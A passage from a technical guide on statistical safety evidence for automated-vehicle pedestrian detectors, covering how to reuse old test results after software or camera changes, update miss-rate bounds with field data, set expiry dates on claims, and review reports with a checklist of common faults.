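If a full test is too expensive, the developers can carry over part of the old evidence by looking for encounters that only the new version misses. The new version can miss a pedestrian whom the old one also missed or one whom the old one detected, so

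new miss rate ≤ old miss rate + share of encounters that only the new version misses.

Software can find most candidates for the last term without labels by running both versions on new recordings and listing where only the old one reports a pedestrian. Suppose the old version reports 20,000 pedestrians in random recordings that neither version trained on, and labellers confirm that the new version misses 10 of them. The 97.5% upper bound on this share is 0.09%. The old version's bound at the same confidence is 0.72%. Adding the two shows that the new version's miss rate is at most 0.81%, with 95% confidence.

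This method can show that the new version isn't much worse, but it can't account for the new version's improvements. It also requires checking the 20,000 reports, since false alarms among them would make the share look too small. Labelling a random sample of the reports where both versions agree is enough to correct for that.

A new camera is a bigger change. Burton and colleagues warn that a network can come to depend on hidden features of lenses, image filters and buffers. Developers can't test the new system by replaying old recordings, because those don't contain what the new camera would have seen. They can save some work by driving with both cameras mounted. Both then record the same people, so one set of labels can serve both after an adjustment for the difference in position. Moving the same camera from a car to a lorry raises the same problem, because pedestrians look different from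 higher up.

Old results can also serve as prior evidence, for instance in conservative Bayesian inference, but someone then has to justify how relevant they are to the new version.

### Updating the claim with field data

ISO/PAS 8800 includes clauses on collecting field data, re-evaluating the safety argument periodically, and retraining and re-approving AI systems. Updating the statistics in the argument is simple if the detector and the population are unchanged. Suppose the developers plan in advance to label 4,000 random encounters from the first year of operation, and then find 5 misses among them. Adding these to the original test gives 7 misses in 5,000 encounters, and the bound falls from 0.63% to 0.26%.

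Pooling can also hide a problem. If the same audit finds 20 misses, the pooled result is 22 in 5,000, with a bound of 0.63%, so the claim appears to stand exactly as before. But the observed miss rate in the field is 0.5%, two and a half times the original rate, and the field data alone give a bound of 0.73%. Developers should therefore compute the bound for the recent data separately, and pool only if they have good reason to believe nothing has changed.

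Crash reports provide direct evidence about harm, but they can't replace the audit, because a miss that harms nobody may leave no record. By the rule of three, 30 million hours without serious harm to a pedestrian from a missed detection would show with 95% confidence that the rate of such harm is below 10⁻⁷ per hour. A fleet of 10,000 cars driving eight hours a day would take about a year to log those hours. Until then, the public would bear the risk that the test was meant to rule out, and each substantial software update would restart the count.

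A claim should also have an expiry date. In Kläs and colleagues' example, the probability of being outside the intended conditions increases over time, as new signs, buildings and kinds of road user appear. Suppose the detector's bound from the test is 0.15%, there are no monitors, and this probability rises from zero by 0.05 percentage points a year. The total reaches the limit of 0.20% after one year, even if the detector works as well as it did at the start.

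### A reviewer's checklist

A reviewer should ask for the summary and a list of every trial, including its drive, place, time, label and result. Anyone can use this list to recompute the bound, count the drives with errors and check for missing trials. If 1,000 encounters were recorded but only 987 were scored, the reviewer can count the other 13 as misses. Adding the 2 known misses gives 15 in 1,000 and raises the bound to 2.3%, so the reasons for excluding those 13 matter more than the choice of formula.

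| Fault | Sign in the report | Question to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong denominator | A very low rate per frame or per decision | On how many trials was this error possible? |
| Undefined population | No places, dates or shares of night and rain | Which encounters could have entered the sample? |
| Convenience sample | "Representative scenarios" with no account of how anyone chose them | What was each trial's chance of selection? |
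| Excluded trials | Totals that do not add up | What is the bound if every excluded trial counts as an error? |
| Leakage | A random split of frames into training and test data | Does any drive or place appear in both? |
| Overlooked objects | Labellers reviewed only disagreements with the detector | Who looked for pedestrians missed by both? |
| Correlated trials | Many frames, but no number of drives | How many separate drives are there, and how many contain errors? |
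| Unsuitable formula | A "±" range around a rate near zero, or a bound of zero | Which method is it, and is the level one-sided or two-sided? |
| Stopping at a good moment | An odd sample size and a bound just below the limit | When did the developers fix the sample size? |
| Reused test set | Many versions scored on the same data | How many results did the developers see before choosing this version? |
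| Outdated evidence | A test older than the current software or sensor | Which version did the test use, and what has changed since? |
| Assumed independence | A tiny rate obtained by multiplying larger ones | How often did the channels fail together in the test? |
| Dominant prior | A Bayesian bound far below 3 divided by the number of trials | What was the bound before the test? |
| Missing link to harm | A bound with no target, or a target with no derivation | How many people could be harmed per million hours at this rate? |
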